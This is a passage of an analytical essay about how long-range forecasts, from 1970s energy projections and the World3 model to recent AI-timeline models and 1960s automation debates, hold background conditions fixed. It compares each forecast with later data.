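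Ascher called the continued use of an assumption after evidence has made it out of date "assumption drag". The energy forecasts of 1975 and 1979 look like examples. The forecasters knew about the embargo, and Dupree lowered the official figure by 29 exajoules because of it, but both forecasts were still more than 60 percent too high.

Assumption drag is easier to recognise afterwards than at the time, though. A forecaster in 1975 had two years of unusual data to weigh against several decades of steady growth. Demographers had faced the same problem with the wartime rise in births. Anyone who abandons an assumption at the first contrary figure will often be wrong too, so Ascher's idea is more useful as a reason to recheck assumptions than as a rule for when to drop them.

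Forecasters' general outlook also affects which assumptions they find believable. Craig and colleagues describe a survey in which nearly 200 energy experts graded the analytical quality of a dozen studies from the 1970s. Before they knew how close Lovins's total would be, experts who favoured growth and nuclear power gave him an E, the lowest grade, while those more worried about the environment gave him an A minus.

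Ascher expected short-term forecasts to improve but doubted that long-term ones would, because society as a whole changes too quickly and unexpectedly. He also warned that nobody had decent guidelines for choosing among methods.

### How World3 links population, industry and pollution

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) was a more ambitious attempt to model the rest of the world. Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. Their computer model, World3, simulates the years 1900 to 2100 and treats the world as a single economy.

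World3 tracks quantities that build up or run down, such as people, factories and pollution, with equations for how fast each one changes. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) lists its five sectors as population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two loops produce growth. In one, more people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. In the other, more factories produce more goods, and people invest some of those goods in building further factories.

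Other links slow growth down. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) describes one of them. A growing population goes with more industrial output, and the resulting pollution reduces food production, which holds back the population. Growth also slows as the easily reached deposits run out, because extraction then takes up more of the world's industrial capital and leaves less for food, services and new factories. In the "business as usual" scenario, industry declines first and population follows.

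A simplified calculation, much cruder than World3, shows why a larger stock of resources buys less time than one might expect. Suppose a resource would last S years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate g. It then runs out after

T = ln(1 + gS) / g

years. With S = 100 and growth of 4 percent a year, T is about 40 years. If the stock turns out to be twice as large, T is about 55 years, so doubling it adds only 15. But if efficiency improves fast enough to stop use from growing, the original stock lasts the full 100 years. Much therefore depends on whether g stays the same as the resource becomes scarce.

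Economists including Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen objected that the World3 model had no prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it, look for more and invent substitutes. Craig and colleagues report that once critics added innovation and substitution to the model, it no longer tended towards collapse.

Meadows and colleagues replied that they had run scenarios with faster technical progress than the world had ever achieved, and that declines still followed unless people also chose to limit industrial growth and family size. The two sides made different assumptions about cost. In the scenario with the most technology, progress continues, but its cost eventually takes up too much of industrial output. If substitutes stay cheap, as they often have, the critics are right.

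Prices also do less to limit pollution than to relieve shortages of metals, because polluters often don't pay for the harm they do. Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* cites an estimate that fossil fuels alone receive indirect subsidies worth 6.4 percent of world output.

### Comparing World3 with the data

Meadows and colleagues did not predict that resources would run out by 1990, but some critics dismissed the book because that had not happened. The turning points in all the book's scenarios come after 2000. Meadows and colleagues also said that the scenarios were meant to show how the system behaves, not to predict exact values.

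Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, compared the original scenarios with actual data in 2008, 2012 and 2014. The business-as-usual scenario fitted best each time. Herrington repeated the comparison for ten variables and four scenarios, using a 2004 version of the model and data available in 2019. The last column of the table shows how often each scenario was the closest match. Scenarios could tie on a variable, and for two variables no scenario was close enough to count.

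| Scenario | What it assumes | What happens in the model | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Past patterns continue | Collapse as resources run short | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline as technology gets expensive, but no collapse | 7 |
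| Stabilized world | The same technology, with limits on industry and family size | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

This is weaker support for the model than it sounds. The scenarios hardly diverge before 2020, so the data provide little evidence about which is right. Because the units differed, Herrington scaled several of the data series to match the model in 1990, which guaranteed that they would agree at that point. Most of the curves also continue earlier growth up to the present, so a surprise-free projection from 1990 would probably have fitted many of them about as well. World3 differs from such a projection in its turning points, which the comparison could not test.

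The counts also depend on small differences. For human welfare, the comprehensive technology scenario counted as the best fit because its rate of change differed from the data by 40 percent, within Herrington's limit of 50 percent. The next two scenarios differed by 62 and 67 percent. Herrington warns that another year of data could change such a result.

The scenario that Turner favoured is no longer among the closest. By about 1990 it was clear that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the 1972 business-as-usual scenario assumed, and Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, suggested that pollution, especially greenhouse gases, would stop growth instead. He may be right, but the forecast that growth would end stayed the same while the main reason for it changed.

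Nebel and colleagues went further and had a program adjust 35 of the model's parameters to fit about 50 years of data as closely as possible. Their measure of total error fell by 18 percent compared with business as usual. The fit improved for five variables, including industrial output and pollution, but got worse for food, resources and human welfare, where the error doubled. The new version still has growth followed by collapse, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

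The collapse persisted after recalibration, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on exact parameter values. Turner had reached a similar conclusion after rerunning changes that critics said would alter the results. But Nebel and colleagues kept the model's structure, so their search couldn't show whether World3 needs prices or better substitutes. Better tests are coming soon, because the standard run has industrial output starting to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to Resilience, an environmental website. The recalibration delays the test by a few years.

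### What the wider studies still held fixed

| Study | What could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | World politics, within limits | Growth of the major economies |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | Energy prices and the economy | How people respond to prices |
| World3 | Population, industry, food, resources and pollution, each affecting the others | The equations that connect them |

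World3 came closest to letting the background vary, because its parts respond to one another. Kahn and Wiener and most of the energy forecasters mainly replaced one fixed background with another. They let incomes or energy use change, but assumed that existing trends, or existing relationships between two quantities, would continue. These assumptions are harder to notice than fixed levels, because all the numbers in the forecast still change.

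Trends predicted some things better than others. Kahn and Wiener's figure for world population was about 5 percent too high, much closer than their estimate of American GNP. Most of the people who will become parents in the next few decades are already alive, and family size usually changes gradually, though the baby boom was an exception. Energy use depended more on decisions that people could change within a few years if they had a reason to.

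Craig and colleagues make a similar contrast between satellites and energy use. Engineers can predict an orbit very precisely because the laws that govern it don't change over time or with conditions outside the model. The relationships in long-range energy models change in both ways. Adding variables doesn't remove this problem, because each new link may also change. Even cross-impact analysis, which records how each event alters the probability of the others, depends on someone's estimates of those links.

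No one has scored scenario studies and single-technology forecasts on the same scale, so we can't say which were more accurate overall. But the wider studies also missed concurrent changes. Kahn and Wiener excluded economic stagnation by definition, and World3 had no governments that could decide to stop selling oil. Wack's group at Shell did consider that possibility, in a much narrower study of one industry.

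## Where do forecasts of AI timelines hold the world fixed?

Forecasters of AI timelines mostly study the chips, software and research of a few AI companies. They usually assume that the rest of the world will keep supplying money and electricity and won't interfere.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. Nobody knew how much computation this would take, so Cotra used rough guides from biology, called biological anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra put most weight on estimates in between, for training an artificial neural network comparable to the brain.

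In this model, training becomes affordable in the first year when

S × P × A ≥ R

R is the computation needed with the algorithms of 2020. S is the money someone will spend on one training run, P is the computation a dollar buys, and A is the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020. Cotra assumed that S, P and A would grow along trends and arrived at a central estimate of about 2050.

In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom and correctly expecting AI to improve as people used more computation. But 2050 now looks much too late, and Alexander mainly blames Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later estimated that the computation needed for language models halved about every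 eight months.

As a rough calculation, suppose that in 2020 the largest affordable training run was too small by a factor of ten billion. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, spending doubles every two years and the computation needed halves every 2.5 years, the gap closes in about 26 years, in 2046. If the computation needed halves every eight months instead, the gap closes in about 14 years, in 2034. An error in one of the three trends therefore moves the date by 12 years, even though the model lets all three quantities change.

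Cotra also left out AI's own help with research, which makes the forecast date too late. The forecast also leaves out regulation and a possible war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, which makes the date too early. The formula gives the year when someone could afford the training run, so it is closer to a conditional forecast than to a prediction that someone will carry out the run.

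### Extending METR's line

METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can do. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50 or 80 percent of the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anyone can extend this trend to estimate when AI will be able to do tasks that take a person a month or a year.

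The line got steeper in 2026. Most forecasters had expected the 80 percent length to reach three hours by the end of the year, but it did so in April, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table extends the line from that point.

| Doubling time | Tasks of one work-year (2,000 hours) | Tasks of three work-years (6,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
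| 7 months | Autumn 2031 | Autumn 2032 |
| 4 months | Mid-2029 | End of 2029 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo changed both assumptions in the spring. He shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and he lowered the task length that would signal automated coding from three years to one after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In the table, the doubling time matters more than the threshold. It is also unclear whether any particular task length means AI can replace a programmer.

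This is single-technology extrapolation, but the trend line reflects more than one technology. Because the horizontal axis is time, the slope includes the effects of past growth in spending, chips, staff and training methods. Extending the line assumes that their combined effect will continue. The forecast date will be too early if investment slows, and too late if AI increasingly speeds up research.

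A new method has already changed the slope once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Those forecasts were too low, and other people's were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics was about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

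### A model in which AI speeds up its own development

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published a model that lets some background conditions change in response to AI progress. It forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AIs. As AI does more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments, algorithms improve faster, and better algorithms produce more capable AI. But the forecasters set the paths of computing power and the number of human researchers in advance.

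The group first used METR's task lengths to decide how capable an automated coder must be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added revenue and the factor by which AI speeds up coding as alternatives. In the simplest version of the speed-up method, u is the speed-up and u − 1 is what AI adds. Kokotajlo's middle guess is that u − 1 doubles every five months. His guess for u was 2 in August 2026 and 20 for an automated coder. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

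That date depends on the present-day value of u, which nobody has measured well. The same method gives the spring of 2030 if u was 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and September 2027 if u was 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey.

The August update also clarified what the forecasts assume. The AI Futures Project's supporting documents had implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but the group admitted that "we hadn’t thought much about this", and some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. The dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts therefore hold politics fixed on purpose, and a reader who wants to know when the technology will actually arrive has to add a delay.

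The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. Eli Lifland thinks scarce training data would probably make the date somewhat later. Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 percent, partly to allow for problems nobody has thought of.

| Method | Follows a trend | Responds to AI | Omissions that make the date too early | Omissions that make the date too late |
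|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Spending, computing prices, algorithms | Nothing | Regulation, war, shortages | AI's help with research |
| METR's line | All inputs together | Only as much as in the past | Slower growth in spending or chips, regulation | A growing speed-up from AI |
| AI Futures model | Computing, human staff | Coding, research, algorithms | Deliberate slowdown, scarce data | AI's help with designing and making chips |

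### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The AI Futures model gives early dates largely because AI helps to improve AI, so its forecasts depend heavily on the size of that help, which has been hard to measure. In METR's first trial, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers. By February 2026, METR (2026) had data suggesting that newer tools sped them up, but it could no longer trust the method because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up.

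Counting code is easier but less informative. In July, METR (2026) considered what it would mean if Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code. If coding had taken half their time and the new code was as good as the old, a standard economic formula gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing researchers and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed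 that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues in three steps that researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

1. Capability grows through both larger training runs and better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply between half and two thirds of the growth, and training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
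2. Better algorithms need both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra squares 2 to 3 and gets 4 to 9.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the new pace takes more labour than reaching it. Cotra's rough figure for today is 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally.

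The second step affects the result most and is the least certain. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up of labour very unlikely, but estimated that it would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. On that estimate, METR's finding would require a speed-up of only about fourfold.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by moving their forecasts a long way. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. They now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". So the feedback they built into their model still seems to have been too weak.

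Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and investment in the organisation. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, later called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November.

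These statements can both be true. AI can contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up progress, if new ideas are getting harder to find and progress would otherwise have slowed. DeepMind may also have changed between the two dates, or Kavukcuoglu may have spoken more loosely in an interview than the company would write in a technical report. The companies may also really differ.

I expect most outsiders to find METR's number hard to weigh, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic's jump might instead have come from an unusually large increase in training computation that the company couldn't sustain. METR's later assessment makes it less likely that this explains the whole jump. Still, extrapolating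 the speed-up gives dates that are too early if much of it came from a one-off increase, and leaving it out gives dates that are too late if it is real and growing.

### From $20 billion to $100 trillion

When the AI Futures Project introduced its model, it also described a cruder method, which it called partly silly. The leading AI company had annual revenue of about $20 billion and revenue was growing 4.1-fold a year. One can simply ask when it would reach $100 trillion, a sum close to the output of the whole world. With growth factor g, the time in years is

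t = ln(5,000) / ln(g)

because $100 trillion is 5,000 times $20 billion. With g = 4.1 the answer is 6.0 years, and with g = 2 it is 12.3.

| Years from the start | Growing 4.1-fold | Growing twofold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 1 | $82 billion | $40 billion |
| 2 | $336 billion | $80 billion |
| 3 | $1.4 trillion | $160 billion |
| 4 | $5.7 trillion | $320 billion |
| 5 | $23 trillion | $640 billion |
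| 6 | $95 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The method has some merit, because revenue shows what people will pay for AI, which a benchmark doesn't. It has also done well so far. Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in September 2026 at around $65 billion. Nine months earlier, OpenAI led with $20 billion, so the leading company's revenue was growing faster than 4.1-fold a year.

The first two rows after the start need only a very successful company. After that a lot of other things have to change.

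- **Incomes.** Sales can exceed world output, since companies sell to one another, but AI's customers would need to become much richer or stop buying most other things.
- **Robots.** People spend much of their money on housing, food, transport and care. To earn that money, AI would need a complementary technology that can do physical work cheaply.
- **Computing and electricity.** If each chip earned what it earns now, the company would need 5,000 times as many chips, and the power to run them.
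- **Competition.** Rivals would have to be unable to push prices down.
- **Politics.** Governments would have to leave alone a company that took in more money than they did, without taxing it heavily, breaking it up or taking it over.

Most of these could stop revenue from growing, so leaving them out makes the date for $100 trillion too early. But if competition makes prices fall quickly, AI could be doing most of the world's work while earning much less than $100 trillion, and someone who uses that revenue to predict when capable AI will arrive would expect it too late.

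The August version of the method dealt with some of this by estimating revenue from AI capability instead of from the date. The AI Futures Project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Extrapolating that relationship allows for a slowdown in building data centres. But it leaves out profit margins and how companies divide their chips between research and customers, so the forecasters guessed that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, rather than the tenfold Anthropic had achieved for several years.

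### What changed around AI in 2026

Several of the conditions behind these forecasts changed during the year. Changes in investment mostly made the forecast dates earlier. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July, whereas superforecasters (people with outstanding records at prediction) had expected $90 billion by December. Revenue helps pay for data centres, and Halstead wrote in August that he expected more spending on them than the model assumed, since its figures dated from the previous December.

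More spending doesn't immediately produce more chips. In a forecast reported by Android Authority in December, the market research firm IDC said that supply agreements and committed AI orders were taking about half of the world's memory capacity. IDC expected phone and PC shipments to fall by about 14 percent in 2026. A shortage delays AI by making computing more expensive, but AI companies are outbidding phone makers, so much of this shortage falls on people who want a cheap phone. A forecaster who predicted AI progress from total memory production would therefore expect too large a delay.

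Todd noted in the spring that computing prices might be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving faster than the supply of chips was growing. The price of computing therefore depends partly on AI, but Cotra's 2020 model assumed it would fall along its own trend. Holding that trend fixed makes the forecast date for advanced AI too early, although the better algorithms that raise the price also make each chip more useful.

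A company can sometimes build a data centre faster than a utility can build the power lines to it, and then the chips sit unused or the company has to generate its own power. The line on METR's graph includes any such delays that have already happened, but not the larger ones that may come when data centres use a much larger share of a region's power. Leaving those out makes the forecast date too early.

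Politics was harder to predict. In February the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its AI. A federal judge blocked the label. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) adds that the Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove safeguards, while OpenAI accepted the terms and expanded its contract. Losing the government as a customer would slow a company down, but pressure to remove safeguards might speed it up, so a forecast that left out politics could have been too early or too late.

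Companies also held models back. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to roughly 40 organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. In September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had fallen short in alignment tests, Reuters reported, though a successor came out in November. A forecast of when the public could use such models would have been too early if it ignored these decisions. Holding models back delays an automated coder less, since a company can use a model for its own research without selling it.

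People can also respond to the forecast itself, as Boeing's engineers did when they expected supersonic aircraft to take over. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If the forecast led governments and companies to agree to a pause, its condition of no slowdown would no longer hold.

### How AI 2027 has fared

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) also tried to describe the world around AI. Their scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through a race with China that ends in superhuman AI, and it includes government contracts, spies and public protests as well as benchmark scores. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but many readers missed that their median dates were later.

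The forecasters behind AI 2027 were the first to grade it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that numerical measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. By August the group put overall progress at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. FutureSearch, which had contributed its own timelines to the original project, checked the scenario in April but did not give a score.

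| Kind of prediction | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 74.5% |
| Technical | AI trained to code also becomes good at hacking | Happened, and Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws |
| Technical | AI roughly doubles the speed of AI software research by the end of 2026 | Behind in February, probably ahead by November |
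| Commercial | Leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Commercial | Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Political | The Pentagon works more closely with the leading company | A contract, then open conflict with Anthropic and a larger role for OpenAI |
| Political | China merges its AI projects and makes computing a priority in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
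| Social | The public comes to see AI as a major issue | The group's largest error, on the survey it had chosen |

The technical and commercial predictions mostly got the direction right and the speed wrong, while the political and social ones more often got the direction or the people involved wrong. Wise and the graders of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein found a similar pattern, but there are few predictions here, and their graders judged the political ones loosely. For example, FutureSearch saw a striking match between the scenario's sidelining of "AI safety sympathizers" and the government's treatment of Anthropic. In the scenario those people were employees of the leading company, so a strict grader would probably mark the prediction wrong. The predicted Chinese mobilisation, which did not happen, is a clearer miss. The scenario used Chinese competition as a reason for hurrying, so the lack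 of mobilisation should have slowed things down, but the companies still raced one another.

In February the group calculated that if progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That calculation assumes a constant ratio between the real pace and the scenario's. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The February ratio had left out an acceleration, so its dates now look too late.

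### Ten conditions for 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made nearly the opposite choice in their 2023 essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. They used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at or below human cost. They listed ten conditions and multiplied the probabilities.

| Condition | Probability |
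|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
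| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deserve credit for including conditions that other forecasters had assumed, but those conditions are not why their estimate is so low. The last five, which require the world to stay calm, multiply to 38 percent. The first five multiply to 1.1 percent, so the estimate would be only 1.1 percent even if the last five were certain to hold.

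Critics objected mainly that the conditions can make up for one another. If algorithms turn out better than expected, AI needs fewer chips and less electricity, and costs less to run. Suppose success depends on the sum of five independent quantities, each equally likely to be above or below average. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that the sum is above average is one half. Treating each condition as a separate requirement makes the forecast date too late, for the same reason that leaving out substitutes made the earlier five-condition calculation too pessimistic.

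The conditions also depend on one another. AI that could do research would help people design chips and robots, so success at the first steps should raise the probability of the later ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. That is the correct way to multiply, but the conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. To estimate the fifth, one has to judge whether a world that already has cheap, fast-learning AI and capable robots could build enough chips and power plants, but people tend to imagine today's world with one thing added.

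Small errors of this kind compound when the ten probabilities are multiplied. The probabilities have a geometric mean of 58 percent. If the correct mean were 80 percent, the product would be 11 percent instead of 0.4 percent, about 27 times as high.

The outside conditions still matter to anyone who rejects the rest of the essay, though less for short forecasts. If the rate of risk is constant, a 38 percent chance of avoiding derailment over the 20 years from 2023 implies a 91 percent chance over any two of those years. Wars and depressions may therefore require only a modest correction to a forecast of automated research in 2027 or 2028. The risk of regulation probably isn't constant, because the closer people think AI is to replacing its own researchers, the more reason they have to try to stop it.

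## Where do forecasts of AI's effects hold the world fixed?

Even if we knew exactly when AI would be able to do a job, we would still have to forecast how many people would keep doing it. That number depends on wages, demand, the law and what other work those people could find. Americans argued about the same problem in the 1960s, when computers had begun to run machine tools and keep accounts, and we can now check their predictions.

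### The automation debate of the 1960s

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) warned President Johnson in a memorandum that jobs were disappearing. Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Robert Heilbroner and Michael Harrington, who wrote about American poverty. They thought that combining computers with self-regulating machines, which they called "cybernation", would bring almost unlimited output with less and less human labour.

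They cited recent evidence that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year since 1960, while unemployment had stayed at 5.5 percent or higher. They estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work, twice the official number. By their count, private industry's own efforts had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. They expected no significant growth in private jobs in the coming years if automation also spread through services. They wanted the government to guarantee every family an income.

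The committee considered some other changes in the world. The other two revolutions were in weapons and civil rights, and the committee warned in its memorandum that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending. But it held fixed the government's ability to raise demand. Spending had not grown fast enough to employ everyone, and the committee expected that raising it enough would get harder each year.

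Congress had cut taxes a few weeks before the committee wrote, and spending on the Vietnam War then rose. Unemployment fell from 5.2 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent in 1969, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and employment rose from 69.3 million to 77.9 million.

Congress had also created a commission to study the question. Its members included Daniel Bell and Robert Solow, and its report was the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). The Commission saw less of a break in technology than the committee had. Outside farming, growth in output per hour had risen only from 2 percent a year before the war to 2.5 percent after it. The Commission also argued that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Unemployment falls only if

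growth of output > growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force − decline in hours worked

The Commission expected output per hour to grow by about 2.8 percent a year and the labour force by 1.9 percent, while hours per worker had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent. Output therefore had to grow by about 4.3 percent a year just to keep unemployment steady, but the economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 percent for long. The Commission's optimism depended on the government keeping demand growing.

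Assuming 3 percent unemployment, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that 88.7 million people would be employed in 1975, but the actual number was 85.8 million. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, counts this among the Bureau's more accurate projections, with an error of 3.2 percent.

Two errors had partly cancelled out, and neither had much to do with automation. The projection implied a labour force of 91.4 million, but the real one was 93.8 million, partly because more women took paid work than forecasters expected. The gap was probably larger than these figures show, because the Commission counted workers from age 14 and the official series now starts at 16. At 3 percent unemployment, the real labour force would have meant 2.3 million more jobs than projected. But unemployment was 8.5 percent in the recession that followed the oil shock, which took 5.1 million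 jobs off that total.

The Commission also forecast nonwhite unemployment in 1975 under two assumptions. If nonwhite workers kept their 1964 share of each occupation, their unemployment rate would be more than five times the national rate. If they kept moving into better jobs as fast as they had been, it would be about two and a half times the national rate. In 1975 Black unemployment was 14.8 percent, about 1.7 times the national rate. Both projections overestimated the ratio, but the one that continued the trend was much closer than the one that held occupational shares fixed. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination in hiring, may explain some of the remaining difference.

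Employment in individual occupations was harder to forecast than total employment. The Bureau expected the number of college teachers to fall in the 1980s because there would be fewer people aged 18 to 24. But colleges enrolled more older students and a larger share of young people, so the number of teachers rose. Carey and Kasunic (1982) found that cashiers and bank tellers had gained many more jobs by 1980 than the Bureau had projected, although people had been predicting a cashless society.

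### Herbert Simon's argument

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, agreed with the Commission about jobs. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he replied to Heilbroner's review of his book *The Shape of Automation*. Simon wrote that machines had pushed workers out of farming and manufacturing but not out of the labour market. After half a century of rapid technical change, unemployment was below 4 percent. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment.

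Later employment figures support Simon. In 2025, 163.5 million Americans had jobs, and 59.7 percent of adults were in work, up from 55.7 percent in 1964. But he was wrong about incomes. He expected the average family to have $14,000 a year in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, in 1966 dollars. Doubling in 20 years takes growth of 3.5 percent a year, though Heilbroner, quoted in *Automation Anxiety* (2013), gave the assumed rate as 3 percent when he mocked where it led. Average family income in 2006 was about $77,000, or roughly $12,400 in 1966 dollars using the consumer price index, which was still below Simon's figure for 1986.

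| Forecaster | Let vary | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad Hoc Committee | Weapons, civil rights, military spending | The difficulty of raising demand | Expected few new private jobs, but total employment rose by 16.5 million by 1975 |
| National Commission | Productivity, labour force, hours, demand | Unemployment of 3 percent in 1975 | Employment about 3 percent too high |
| Simon | The kinds of work people do, through markets | Fast income growth | Right about employment, more than twice too high on incomes |

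Simon had also predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. His employment forecast came true even though this one was far off. He thought people would still have jobs even if machines could do everything, because they would specialise in whatever they did relatively well. That claim remains untested, since people in 1985 could still do a great deal that machines could not. The long record of rising employment is good evidence about machines that replace some kinds of work, but much weaker evidence about AI that could replace nearly all of them.

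### Jobs that machines could do

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University asked in *The Future of Employment* (2013) which American jobs computers could take over. With other machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They fitted a statistical model to nine features of each job, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations above 70 percent accounted for 47 percent of American employment.

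Frey and Osborne wrote that almost half of all jobs were potentially automatable over perhaps a decade or two. They said they were not estimating how many would actually be automated. That would depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, which they left out. Many readers still took the estimate as a forecast that these jobs would disappear, which assumes that none of those factors would prevent it.

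American employment rose by about 14 percent between 2013 and 2025, from 143.9 million to 163.5 million. This contradicts the popular reading of Frey and Osborne's estimate but doesn't test the estimate itself, since a computer may be able to do a job that an employer still pays a person to do. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected more directly that people with the same job title do different tasks. Their own estimate, based on what individual workers did, put only 9 percent of American jobs at high risk. Frey and Osborne had in effect treated the content of each occupation as fixed, but employers can give the automatable tasks to a machine and keep the worker for the rest.

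### Radiologists

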